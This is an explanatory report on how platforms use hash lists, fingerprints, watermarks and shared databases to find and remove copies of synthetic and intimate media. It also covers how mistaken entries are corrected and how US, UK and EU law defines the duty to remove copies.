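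An entry can be correct, however, even when many appeals against it succeed. If many fact-checkers post the fake mayor video and the platform removes their posts, they may all win their appeals even though the video belongs on the list. A run of successful appeals should therefore lead a moderator to review the entry, but it shouldn't trigger automatic deletion.

Appeals can also be too few to reveal a mistake. The Colombian user's post had only three views when Meta removed it, and people may not bother to appeal the removal of a picture they have forgotten. They probably appeal labels even less often, since the post stays up. A platform therefore also needs to check samples of its entries, starting with those that match the most posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks under each policy, which would show where mistaken entries are most common.

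### How a reversal should spread

When a platform reverses a decision, the reason for the reversal determines which other posts it should change. A wrong match needs a different remedy from a wrong original verdict, as the appeal over the mayor video showed. The cases above add two other situations, copies that are acceptable because of their context and posts that were removed for reasons unrelated to the media.

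| Reason for the reversal | Other copies | Entry in the hash list |
|---|---|---|
| The upload was not a copy | Leave the decision in place | Keep |
| Context excused this copy | Review copies in a similar context | Keep, but send future matches to a moderator |
| The original verdict was wrong | Reverse every action based on it | Delete or correct |
| The decision concerned the account, not the media | Reverse any action taken because of a match | Delete |

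To reverse every action based on a wrong verdict, the platform must have recorded which entry caused each removal, label and strike. It must also have kept the removed posts so that it can restore them. If moderators listed several edited versions of the same picture, each version has its own fingerprint, and deleting one entry leaves the others active. The platform should link all entries based on the same decision so that it can correct them together.

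A platform can also list media as acceptable. Meta told the Board that it can use its banks to make software ignore an image and to guide reviewers who come across it. Listing the cartoon this way would make other reviewers less likely to repeat the mistake. But software needs a strict matching threshold for such a list. If a platform listed the genuine recording of the mayor and used a loose visual match, the list could also protect the fabricated version.

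Decisions to add a label or remove a post need to apply to older copies too. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to search existing posts as well. If it had added the Kurdish audio to a bank that checked only new uploads, the post with 200,000 views would have stayed unlabelled. Searching existing posts takes more computing power and does more damage if a bank entry is wrong. A match removed the Colombian post when it was 16 months old.

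Delays make any correction less valuable. Meta says that most views happen in the first few days after posting. If a platform wrongly removes a genuine campaign video and restores it a month later, few people will see it, and the election may be over. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta set a time limit for deleting a mistaken entry once a review is triggered.

The platform also has to decide whether to keep removing copies that match an entry during that review. For a political cartoon, it makes sense to suspend automatic removal at once after several successful appeals, because a few more days online will probably do little harm even if the entry was correct. For an intimate deepfake, the platform should keep removing copies until a moderator has checked the entry, because the person shown cannot undo the exposure if the appeals were mistaken.

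## Newly generated variants and filters on AI output

A platform can extend or reverse a decision only across files that its software recognises as copies. After a platform rules on a synthetic video of a mayor calling off an election, someone can generate a new video showing the same thing. The new video isn't a copy, so it probably won't match any stored hash, and a moderator will have to judge it separately.

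### Where copying ends

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) explains that the video generator Sora started with a clip that looked like static noise and turned it into a video step by step. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. Running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed usually produces practically the same video, so the fingerprints match even though nobody copied a file. With a new seed, the mayor may stand further to the left, in a darker jacket, in front of different curtains. These differences also change a perceptual hash.

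Direct measurements of matching between such variants are scarce. The closest figures are for product photographs, where no fingerprint matched more than 0.7% of different photographs of a listed product. *Reject and Report* (2026), a paper on watermarks for image generators, offers indirect evidence. Its method requires images from one prompt to have similar hashes, so the researchers trained a 128-bit hashing network to give nearby codes to images from the same prompt and distant codes to images from different prompts.

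A platform could use a network like this to look for regenerated versions of a fake picture of the mayor. But the network would also match a satirist's picture made from a similar prompt, so the platform could only use the matches as suggestions for a moderator.

AI retouching is closer to copying because the software starts from the listed file. If someone asks an AI editor to remove a microphone from the lectern, most of the picture stays the same. As the tests of partial edits showed, a copy detector will usually match such a picture but often miss one after a larger edit. The result also depends on which fingerprint the detector uses. Across all the partial edits in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, the smaller DINOv2 model ranked the original first for 93% of pictures, while the ISCC image code did so for only 50%.

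An AI editor can also replace the speaker or the whole scene. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) tested whether a watermark tied to a picture's meaning survives such edits. The researchers generated marked and unmarked pictures from 180 prompts, then had an AI editor replace the main subject, scene or action in both. In one configuration, the detector flagged 22% to 23% of the edited marked pictures and 17% to 22% of the edited unmarked ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The test did not cover fingerprints, but a fingerprint of the original would probably also fail to match many of the edited pictures.

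*EditTrack* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether someone used AI to edit a particular base image into a suspicious one. It reports that its method outperformed existing techniques for detecting AI images and identifying their source, which the researchers adapted to this task. A platform would still need to find the base image first, and the method doesn't yet cover video.

Fingerprints that identify a particular recording will miss a new recording of a cloned voice reading the mayor's script. CLAP, the general-purpose audio descriptor, tolerates more variation but is poor at telling speeches apart. In the benchmark, CLAP ranked the right recording first for 73% of ten-second speech excerpts, while Chromaprint and audfprint did so for all of them.

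Music companies are nevertheless interested in looser matching. *Universal Music Group and Music Generator Udio Struck a Deal* reports that Universal and Sony Music planned to use learned fingerprints from the company SoundPatrol to find generated music related to an original recording. A rights holder can follow up such leads one by one, but "related" would be too loose a standard for removing posts automatically.

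The table applies these distinctions to a listed fake of the mayor. The last column gives expected results, not measurements.

| New file | Made from the listed file? | Would a copy fingerprint match? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompt, settings and seed | No | Almost certainly |
| Same prompt, new seed | No | Rarely |
| Light AI retouching | Yes | Usually |
| AI edit that replaces the speaker and the room | Yes | Probably not |
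| Cloned voice reads the script again | No | Almost never |

The first and fourth rows show that fingerprint matching can be wrong about whether one file came from another. Matching software compares only content, so it will treat an identical picture made independently as a copy and miss a heavily edited version of the listed file.

### What AI services compare with lists

An AI service can compare fingerprints when users upload files, when developers prepare training data, or when the model generates output. Hash-matching suits uploads best, because people often upload files that already exist. Suno, an AI music service, lets users build songs from their own recordings. In 2024, the fingerprinting company Audible Magic announced that its software would check these uploads and block copyrighted recordings. Suno's chief executive wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*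 (Shulman, 2026) that Suno also screens uploaded lyrics with help from Musixmatch and other companies.

Suno describes different precautions for the songs it generates. It left artists' names out of the information attached to its training music. If a prompt names an artist, the service replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics. Staff also review content and investigate reports. None of these measures requires comparing a finished song with a list.

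Developers use hashes on training data mainly to find repeated pictures, as *MONET* did. This can also affect what a model generates later, because models are more likely to memorise pictures that appear many times.

OpenAI similarly distinguished judging content from tracing its origin. Its *Sora 2 System Card* describes steps to filter out videos from Sora's social feed that violate its policies or are unsuitable for younger people. It separately lists tools for assessing whether OpenAI's products made a given video or audio clip. A tracing tool can show that a video came from Sora, but OpenAI acknowledged that whether the video misuses someone's likeness depends on the context.

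### Why known files rarely match new output

An AI service that compared every output with a list of known files would catch two kinds of picture. One is a listed picture that a user uploaded and asked the service to change slightly, which the service could have caught at upload. The other is a listed picture that the model memorised from its training data and reproduced almost exactly.

Text-to-image models occasionally reproduce pictures they have memorised. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a test collection of 1,200 pairs, each matching a picture with one from the training data. Only about 25 pairs were near-duplicates, which the researchers say are rare and difficult to obtain from modern models. This doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers assembled the collection deliberately and included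 examples from earlier studies.

*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) had already proposed checking for copies of training pictures before release. But such a check can make mistakes. When the researchers used SSCD to compare generated pictures with training pictures, some false matches came from a similar style or a simple texture.

When few generated pictures are copies of listed files, false matches can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures a day and compares each with a list of 10 million files, with a false match in one of every billion comparisons. It would get about 100,000 false matches a day. If one picture in a million were a near-copy of a listed file, the check would find at most ten near-copies a day.

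Mistakenly blocking a harmless picture does less damage than removing somebody's post, since the service can generate another with a new seed. But if a match triggers a report to the authorities, 100,000 mistakes a day would be intolerable. The ability to generate new pictures also limits the benefit of the check, because if the service adds a blocked picture to its list, the next picture from the same prompt will probably not match it.

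Most new output therefore needs a classifier. Some classifiers estimate what the content shows, such as nudity or violence. Others estimate whether AI made it, which is useful to platforms that receive files from many generators.

Such a classifier can identify AI music accurately, but altering a track can make it fail. Part of a typical music generator produces faint peaks at predictable frequencies, which depend on the network's design, not its training music. Dugelay and colleagues cite a detector that used these peaks to reach more than 99% accuracy on unaltered tracks. They also report that changing the pitch reduced an earlier detector's accuracy to between 1% and 3%. Their own design remained nearly perfect when the speed changed.

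A classifier of this kind can recognise a regenerated song that no list contains, but it has to know the generator's pattern.

### Fingerprinting everything at creation

A service can fingerprint each output as it creates it, instead of checking whether new output resembles old files. It can then recognise later copies by checking them against a registry of those fingerprints. OpenAI did something like this with Sora. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it said that it had internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". OpenAI repeated the claim in March 2026, but that phrase gives neither a detection rate nor a false-match rate.

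Sora closed on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). People can still share videos they made with it. Whether anyone can trace those videos by fingerprint depends on how long OpenAI keeps its index of fingerprints and whether outsiders can query it.

Singhi and colleagues designed DINOHash as part of a registry that several AI companies could share. The proposal works as follows:

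1. A company computes a DINOHash for each picture that it generates.
2. It encrypts the hash with a shared key, signs it to establish who submitted it, and stores it in the registry.
3. Someone who wants to check a picture submits its encrypted hash.
4. The registry computes the Hamming distance to every stored hash without decrypting any of them.
5. Several organisations together decrypt the result, which reveals the likely source of any close match.
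6. If there is no close match, a classifier estimates whether AI made the picture.

No single organisation can decrypt the registry, which matters because a list of everything people generate is sensitive. Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked hash might let someone reconstruct part of the prompt, which could contain personal information. This protection slows matching, since computing on encrypted data takes much longer than comparing ordinary hashes. DINOHash itself also missed most edited copies in the 2026 benchmark.

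Computing fingerprints is inexpensive. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images costs about $0.66 with the smaller DINOv2 model and $1.29 with PDQ. A service that generates 10 million pictures a day would spend less than $15 a day on either. After a year, its registry would hold 3.65 billion entries, taking up about 117 gigabytes as PDQ hashes or 5.6 terabytes as DINOv2 descriptors.

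False matches are a more serious problem. At a rate of one in 100 million comparisons, the lowest the benchmark could measure, an unrelated picture would match about 36 of the 3.65 billion entries on average. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the service would need a rate of roughly one in 370 billion.

Some false matches do no harm. If a user generates four similar pictures and the software confuses them, it still correctly identifies the service that made them. The important error rate is how often it matches pictures from elsewhere, particularly genuine photographs.

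Retouching can cause genuine photographs to be mislabelled. Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine photograph of the mayor, and a reader uses an AI service to brighten the sky. The service registers the retouched version, and the newspaper's original then matches it because the two images are nearly identical. A platform that labelled every match "made with AI" would label the original too. To avoid this, the service could record which outputs began as uploads, and the platform could treat matches to those outputs as a reason to investigate further.

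Even with a perfect registry, moderation decisions would not carry over to regenerated versions. If someone generates a hundred videos of a mayor calling off an election, the registry will contain a hundred unrelated fingerprints. The service could group them if it also kept the prompt or the account behind each one, but it would then have to store far more about its users.

### Music registries

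In April 2025, Udio, another AI music service, said it would automatically register every generated track with Audible Magic so that streaming services and distributors could recognise it (Music Business Worldwide, *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*). Audible Magic (2025) described a database built directly from Udio's output. The companies expected to introduce the system over the following months.

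Six months later, Udio settled a lawsuit with Universal. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that under the deal, users could no longer upload their Udio tracks to streaming services. Udio temporarily restored downloads of existing tracks after users complained. If new tracks stay inside the app, the registry will be useful mainly for tracks that people have already downloaded and for any that get out of the app some other way.

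Suno's earlier agreement with Audible Magic covered uploads, so it didn't create a registry of Suno's output. In August 2026, Shulman wrote that Suno would adopt watermarking and fingerprinting for its songs "in the coming weeks" to help distributors combat fraud and misuse. Udio and Suno have both now announced that they will fingerprint their output, but an announcement doesn't show how many tracks a registry contains or how many copies it finds.

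Audio fingerprints recognise most ordinary copies, so such a registry could work well for tracks whose speed and pitch nobody has changed.

### C2PA soft bindings

In the C2PA provenance standard, a manifest is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic hash ties the manifest to the exact file. Re-encoding the file breaks this link, which the standard calls a hard binding.

A soft binding can help people recover a lost manifest. The creator's software embeds a watermark in the file or computes a fingerprint from it, and a repository stores this identifier with the manifest. Someone who later finds a copy without its manifest can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest in the repository.

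When Kazempourradi and colleagues examined C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms on 16 September 2026, it contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only one fingerprint, ISCC, was an open standard for several kinds of media, and its image code missed more than half of the altered copies in their tests. Most of the other fingerprints were proprietary services, so outsiders can't easily check how well they work.

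C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. The benchmark supports this rule because it shows that a fingerprint can lead to the manifest of a similar picture, and someone who trusted that match would attach the wrong history to the file. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating each match as a possible one that someone must confirm. They also advise services to keep detailed descriptors on their own servers, because anyone who can read a manifest can read the fingerprint in it and may be able to reconstruct a rough version of the picture.

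Young and colleagues recommend that providers of AI generators concentrate on signed provenance and watermarks, and possibly add fingerprints where the risk of abuse is high. This suits a service that controls its own output, because it can watermark every file before release.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI services to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form and to ensure that people can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

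The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June 2026, generally requires signatories to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They may add fingerprinting or logging, but neither is sufficient alone. The Code suggests that fingerprints may suit audio and visual content better, while direct logging may suit text.

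Freshfields notes that the first draft required fingerprints and logs "where necessary", while the final version makes them optional. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that this option requires a registry database. The other options do not, which may partly explain why the drafters made registries optional. Their text also mentions privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of working at scale.

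A signatory that keeps a registry must limit it to output data, keep it secure and delete logs once they have served their purpose. It must also give users control over what it logs and for how long. These rules protect people who generate private pictures, but they may leave moderators without a record when they most need one. If the person who generates the fake mayor video can keep it out of the registry, copies will not match. Copies would also fail to match if a short retention period ended before the fake resurfaced at the next election.

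The Code also states that this provision creates no general commitment to log prompts. A registry that follows it closely may therefore be unable to link different videos generated from the same prompt.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Suno and Udio are not on the list. The law applies to providers in the EU market whether or not they sign, but non-signatories have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

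Signatories must provide tools for detecting their marks, usually free of charge. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have had to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a signal in the file showing which detector to use. If a signatory shuts down a detector without replacing it, the signatory must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content.

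### Watermarks and fingerprints on the same copies

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how much a service would gain by combining a watermark with a fingerprint. They watermarked images, music, speech and video clips, edited the marked files, and checked which method recognised each copy. The table shows one pair of methods for each medium.

| Medium | Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | At least one |
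|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | TrustMark and DINOv2 (smaller version) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal and TMK+PDQF | 92% | 64% | 92% |

Together, the two methods recognised 69% of the copies in the image test. They would have recognised about 85% if their failures had been independent, but they often failed on the same copies. Both performed poorly on large crops, strong rotations, screenshots and pictures laid over another photograph.

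TrustMark still coped better with noise, added text and pictures that had been displayed and recaptured, while DINOv2 did better with meme layouts and added borders. Replacing DINOv2 with the winner of the Image Similarity Challenge raised the combined figure to 78%, but that model's training data had a non-commercial licence.

For audio, the fingerprint accounted for most of the copies recognised. The watermark helped mainly with telephone-quality sound and loud background music. Neither method recognised copies after changes to pitch, tempo or speed. For video, the watermark survived the crops, flips and insertions that made the fingerprints fail, and the fingerprints recognised almost no copies that the watermark missed.

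The 24% and 92% watermark figures measure different tasks, however. In the image and audio tests, the software had to read the exact key, the number hidden in the file. In the video test, it was given the expected key and only had to confirm it. That is easier than finding the right entry in a registry, so the 92% doesn't show how often Video Seal could identify an unknown clip.

AudioSeal's key is also only 16 bits long. That allows 65,536 different values, so a service with millions of tracks could not give each its own key. The watermark may be more useful to a service that only wants to know whether it made a recording, since that doesn't require a separate key for each track.

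Watermarks can also produce false alarms. TrustMark's decoder found what looked like a valid key in 2.7% of 18,000 edited pictures that had no watermark. At that rate, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would wrongly label 2.7 million of them daily if it labelled every picture that appeared to have a key. Checking each key against the registry removes most of these errors, because a random key is unlikely to match a registered one. AudioSeal raised one false alarm in 8,400 checks, and the key it read was not in the registry.

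#### A watermark can move the fingerprint

Embedding a watermark changes a picture slightly, which may be enough to prevent a match. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the fingerprint of each original with that of its watermarked version, before any further editing.

| Fingerprint | Watermarked pictures that no longer matched the unmarked original |
|---|---|
| ISCC image code | 62.0% |
| SSCD | 17.7% |
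| DINOv2 (smaller version) | 5.7% |
| PDQ | 0.3% |

The paper attributes this result to ISCC's trimming of plain borders, a weakness that also appeared in the evasion tests. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, ISCC's detection rate for edited copies fell from 47% to 19%.

The remedy is to add the watermark first and then fingerprint the file users will receive. A service that hardens its pictures against evasion should also fingerprint them afterwards, since hardening alters them too. Sun and colleagues note that weaker hardening reduces the visible distortion but gives less protection.

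It is harder to decide whether to hash or watermark first when the watermark itself contains a hash. In *Reject and Report*, the watermark includes a hash of the picture, so a watermark moved to a different picture would carry the wrong hash. But the generator needs the final picture's hash before it has made that picture. The method therefore generates a draft, hashes it, and then uses closely related noise to generate a final picture with the draft's hash in its watermark. This works only because the hashing network gives the two pictures similar hashes, and generating both roughly doubles the user's wait.

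### Output that stays outside

Filters and registries cover only the services that operate them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open image or voice model and run it privately, where no company sees the prompt or fingerprints the result. Singhi and colleagues accept that expecting every picture on the internet to be in a registry would be unreasonable, so their design includes a classifier.

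The EU's code encourages developers to build watermarks into their models before release. This would help with the portion of this output that comes from unmodified models, but a person who controls the software could remove the watermark. Singhi and colleagues identify open and leaked models as a weakness of watermarking for this reason.

Registries also omit content that a service generated before it started its registry, content it has since deleted, and fakes that people make with ordinary editing software. If a forger makes the mayor video on a home computer, the platform may find no manifest, watermark or registered fingerprint. A genuine recording from an ordinary phone may also have none of these, so the platform can't tell from their absence which video is real.

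## Hash lists shared between platforms and legal duties to remove copies

A platform's own hash list finds copies only on that platform. After one site removes a fake, the person who posted it can upload it to another, where no moderator has seen it. Charities and industry groups therefore run hash lists that many companies use, and governments have begun to press platforms to search for copies of intimate images. These lists and laws define a copy differently, so a picture that one company must remove may stay up at another.

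### How a StopNCII case works

People who fear that a sexual deepfake of them will spread to social networks can use StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta. Its *FAQ* says that people can submit deepfakes that show them nude or semi-nude, although Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reported that the service doesn't work for AI-generated images. StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, requires users to be adults, be the person shown, and still have the file. To report a fake that somebody else made, they would first have to save a copy of it.

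Software on her device computes the hash, using PDQ or PhotoDNA for a picture and MD5 for a video, and only the hash leaves the device. This protects her privacy well but not perfectly, because a hash can reveal a rough trace of the picture. Hawkes and colleagues also cite research in which people worried that someone could link such hashes back to them. She receives a case number and a PIN. If she loses them, she can no longer check or withdraw her case, because the service keeps no name or account that would identify her.

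StopNCII adds the hash to its list and sends it to its member companies, which compare it with pictures on their services. One answer in the *FAQ* says that a member will remove a matching picture. Other answers, and SWGfL's own description, say that a member's moderators review the match and remove the picture if it breaks that company's policy.

Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures behind its hashes, so the hashes are unverified in the terms of Ofcom's rules. StopNCII therefore passes on a person's claim about a picture, and each member platform makes its own decision. If ten members each find a copy, ten teams of moderators may review it, and they may disagree.

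The woman can follow her case on a dashboard, which may take three to five days to update. She can also withdraw the case, but members may keep enforcing their policies against a picture once they have its hash.

ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, credits StopNCII with protecting more than 500,000 images and videos for 200,000 people and stopping over 10,000 attempts to post them. SWGfL has since put the number of images above one million. The ITU figures work out at about one blocked upload for every 50 files. Many people submit pictures that nobody has posted yet, and some may never appear, so this ratio doesn't mean the service is ineffective. But the count of blocked uploads, like Facebook's figures for the Christchurch video, leaves out copies that the software missed.

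### Four lists and who decides what goes on them

Three other shared lists cover different material. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), is for people who were under 18 in the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a list of child sexual abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the technology industry's database of terrorist content.

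| List | Who decides that a file belongs on it | Has anyone checked the file? | Does it take synthetic media? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | The adult shown in it | No | Yes |
| Take It Down | The person shown in it, if under 18 at the time | No | Yes |
| IWF hash list | IWF analysts | Yes | Yes, if the image is illegal |
| GIFCT database | Member companies, under shared criteria | Yes, at the company that added it | Yes, if it meets the criteria |

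A company can rely on the IWF's list more than on the others because trained analysts have assessed each image against British law. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes validation by child-protection organisations as the normal basis for matching this material, but notes that not every platform scans for it. The IWF also offers small businesses a matching tool, *Image Intercept*, which could help sites that can't afford to build their own.

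Synthetic media is a growing part of this work. In August 2026, IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reported that hundreds of British under-18s who had asked for help with nude or sexual pictures of themselves said someone had faked or manipulated the pictures.

GIFCT works differently because its members add the entries. A hash in its database means that one member thought a file met the criteria. Another company with copies of the file still decides whether to remove them, and it may leave up a news report that a stricter company would delete.

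None of the four lists would accept the fabricated video of the mayor, because it is not intimate, shows no child and promotes no terrorist group. Most political fakes have no comparable shared list, so a platform that has judged one can't count on any other company hearing of it. Sharing verdicts on political speech would carry dangers. If such a list had existed when Meta made its mistake with the Colombian cartoon, every member might have removed the cartoon.

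### Where a shared decision stops

The widest gap is between platforms that share hash lists and those that don't. SWGfL earlier listed nine StopNCII partners: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, Bumble, OnlyFans and the pornography company Aylo. Google has since joined. These services reach billions of people, but forums that exist to trade stolen intimate pictures have no reason to join.

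Hash formats leave another gap, which is largest for video. A member that relies on StopNCII's MD5 hash for a video will miss the video once an app recompresses it. StopNCII warns that cropping, adding a filter or shortening a clip may also prevent a match, and asks people to hash each new version separately. It also advises people to submit a few screenshots with a video, because a site may use a still from it as the thumbnail, which a video hash cannot match.

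Members also choose their own matching thresholds, so two companies may both believe they fully enforce the same list but catch different copies. If an edited picture's PDQ hash differs from the listed one by 26 bits, a company that allows a difference of up to 31 bits will find it, and one that allows only 20 won't.

According to the *FAQ*, StopNCII covers only public-facing services, because most messaging apps encrypt messages and a company can't compute a hash of content it can't read. Software on the user's phone could do the matching before encryption, as Apple once planned for photographs, but the privacy objections that helped end Apple's plan would apply here too.

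A final gap comes from how each company defines intimate images. One woman told researchers that an impostor had used a picture of her in leggings as a profile photo and aimed the account at the Muslim community she came from. She would not have minded the picture in other settings. A list of nude or sexual images would not include it, and a hash contains no information about why it harmed her.

### What survivors describe

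*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people in the United States about reporting intimate images shared without their consent. Most had dealt with several sites, each with its own form and rules. One woman said that once she had learned one site's procedure, the pictures would go up on another. Her photographs stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then people had copied them to many other sites.

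Re-uploads wore people down in a similar way. Someone stole one participant's nude photographs in a breach of Snapchat, and websites posted them with identifying details. The participant no longer had the files, so had to find them again and take screenshots to report them to Google. When Google removed a link, the websites uploaded the pictures again. The participant filled in the form four to six times, two or three days apart.

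A shared hash list could have prevented some of this work. A search engine that had stored a perceptual hash after the first report could have recognised the same picture at a new address. But StopNCII requires people to have the file, so this participant would still have had to look for it at least once. Only one of the 13 people named StopNCII among the services they had dealt with, and that case took two to three years to resolve.

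Another participant discovered that Tumblr used hashes to block child abuse images but not intimate images of adults, and took this as proof that the company could have helped and chose not to. The difference is more justified than she allowed, because an intimate image of an adult may be consensual, whereas child abuse images are illegal regardless of consent. But this doesn't explain why a platform would ignore copies of an image after accepting that the person shown did not consent.

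Thirteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and the researchers sought out people who had reported a lot. The interviews also took place between April and August 2025, before American platforms had to comply with the new federal law. But they do show that, for the people it is meant to help, "consistent enforcement" would have to mean no longer filling in forms, rather than getting the same answer from every form.

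### "Known identical copies" in American law

Before that law, copyright claims were a more reliable way to get deepfake nudes removed. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted deepfake nudes on X and reported some as copyright violations and others as non-consensual nudity. X removed every image reported for copyright within 25 hours, but removed none of the others for more than three weeks. American law already required platforms to act on copyright notices, and the test suggests that this legal duty influenced removal more than the harm did.

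The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. It covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", including those made with AI. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" (the Act, quoted by Latham & Watkins). The signed, written request must identify the picture, help the platform find it, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent.

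Three words in the Act limit the search for copies. "Reasonable" leaves the amount of effort open, and Qiwei and colleagues observe in their interview study that the Act doesn't explain how to measure it. "Known" is stranger, because a platform that never looks for copies may know of none. "Identical" could mean having the same bytes or looking the same to the eye. The second reading makes more sense because platforms often re-encode uploads, but even then the word hardly covers a picture that has had a third of its area cropped out.

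The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces these duties, sometimes describes them more strictly than the Act does. When enforcement began on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) told platforms that they had to "remove duplicates within 48 hours", with no mention of reasonable efforts. Its fuller guidance includes that qualification, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The guidance also encourages, but does not require, platforms to hash what they remove and share the hashes with NCMEC or StopNCII, so one platform can remove a picture without any other platform learning of it.

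Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. Early enforcement has dealt with simpler failures than missed copies. In May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned 12 "nudify" websites, which offer to undress people in photographs, that they had to comply (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026)). In its template for those letters, the FTC objects that the site has no process for requesting removal, and adds that the letter is not a formal finding. In September, the FTC asked victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

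The Act also covers messaging services, but an encrypted service can't search its users' messages. If a recipient reports the picture, the service still won't know about copies in other conversations, and the Act requires it to remove only known copies.

### Britain's search for similar versions

In Britain, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) announced that certain services should match uploads against a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's, without anyone having to report a copy first. The measures took effect on 30 September 2026. Ofcom describes the technology as finding the "same or similar versions" of a picture, and its rules call for perceptual hashing, which covers much more than "identical" copies.

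The measures apply to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and to smaller ones at high risk if they specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom. Services should check new uploads before people can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and check existing content within a reasonable time. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) contains a parallel measure for large general search engines, which is directly relevant to the repeated re-uploads that the Snapchat victim described.

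Two provisions in the Ofcom text would help spread one provider's decisions to others that use the same hash database. A provider should take reasonable steps to get a hash added when it finds an abusive picture missing from a database it uses, and to get a hash removed when it finds that the hash is wrong. SWGfL has described hash sharing between platforms as the next step for StopNCII, whose entries have come from the people shown in the pictures. The list would then include both hashes that a moderator had verified and hashes that nobody had, and members would need to be able to tell them apart.

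The British rules also have gaps. Their exception for video covers any service that relies on StopNCII's MD5 hashes, so a service that fully follows the recommendation may find altered copies of a picture but miss a recompressed copy of a video. The measures also cover only content that people communicate publicly. Even so, Ofcom is focusing its enforcement programme on messaging services, along with pornography sites, because of the risk they pose.

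Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October 2026 the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's hashes, while several others had blocked visitors from the United Kingdom instead. Blocking hides the pictures from viewers in the UK but leaves them online for everyone else, including people abroad who know the woman shown.

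The measures are recommendations, but a company that breaches the underlying duties can be fined up to 10% of its global annual revenue. In its September 2026 announcement, Ofcom also promised to consult by the end of the year on a separate legal change that requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

### Equivalent content in European courts

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting comment about her and any repetition of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law allows a national court to order a host to remove identical content, whoever posts it. The order may also cover equivalent content, where the wording differs but the message remains "essentially unchanged", if the host doesn't have to make an independent assessment of the differences.

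That second condition ties the legal duty to what software can do. A court may not order a host to monitor everything its users post, but it may order a search for particular content that automated tools can recognise. However, the case was about words, and a slightly reworded insult usually keeps its meaning. With a fake picture, a small change to the caption can turn a hoax into a warning.

The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt applied similar reasoning to deepfakes in March 2025. Facebook advertisements for weight-loss products used faked videos of a doctor known from German television. He had notified Meta about one, and a nearly identical one appeared. The court held that after a specific notice, a host must find and block content with the same meaning without waiting for another notice. Its examples resemble the edits in a matching benchmark: the same text and picture in another resolution,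 size or crop, with a colour filter or a new frame, or with an added caption that leaves the statement unchanged.

In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice relied instead on data protection law. An advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site had falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against other sites copying such advertisements.

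Under *Russmedia*, it hardly matters whether an upload is a copy, because the operator has to check the first version as carefully as any later one. The judgment concerned a marketplace for advertisements, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to social networks, where checking everyone's consent before publication would be a far larger task.

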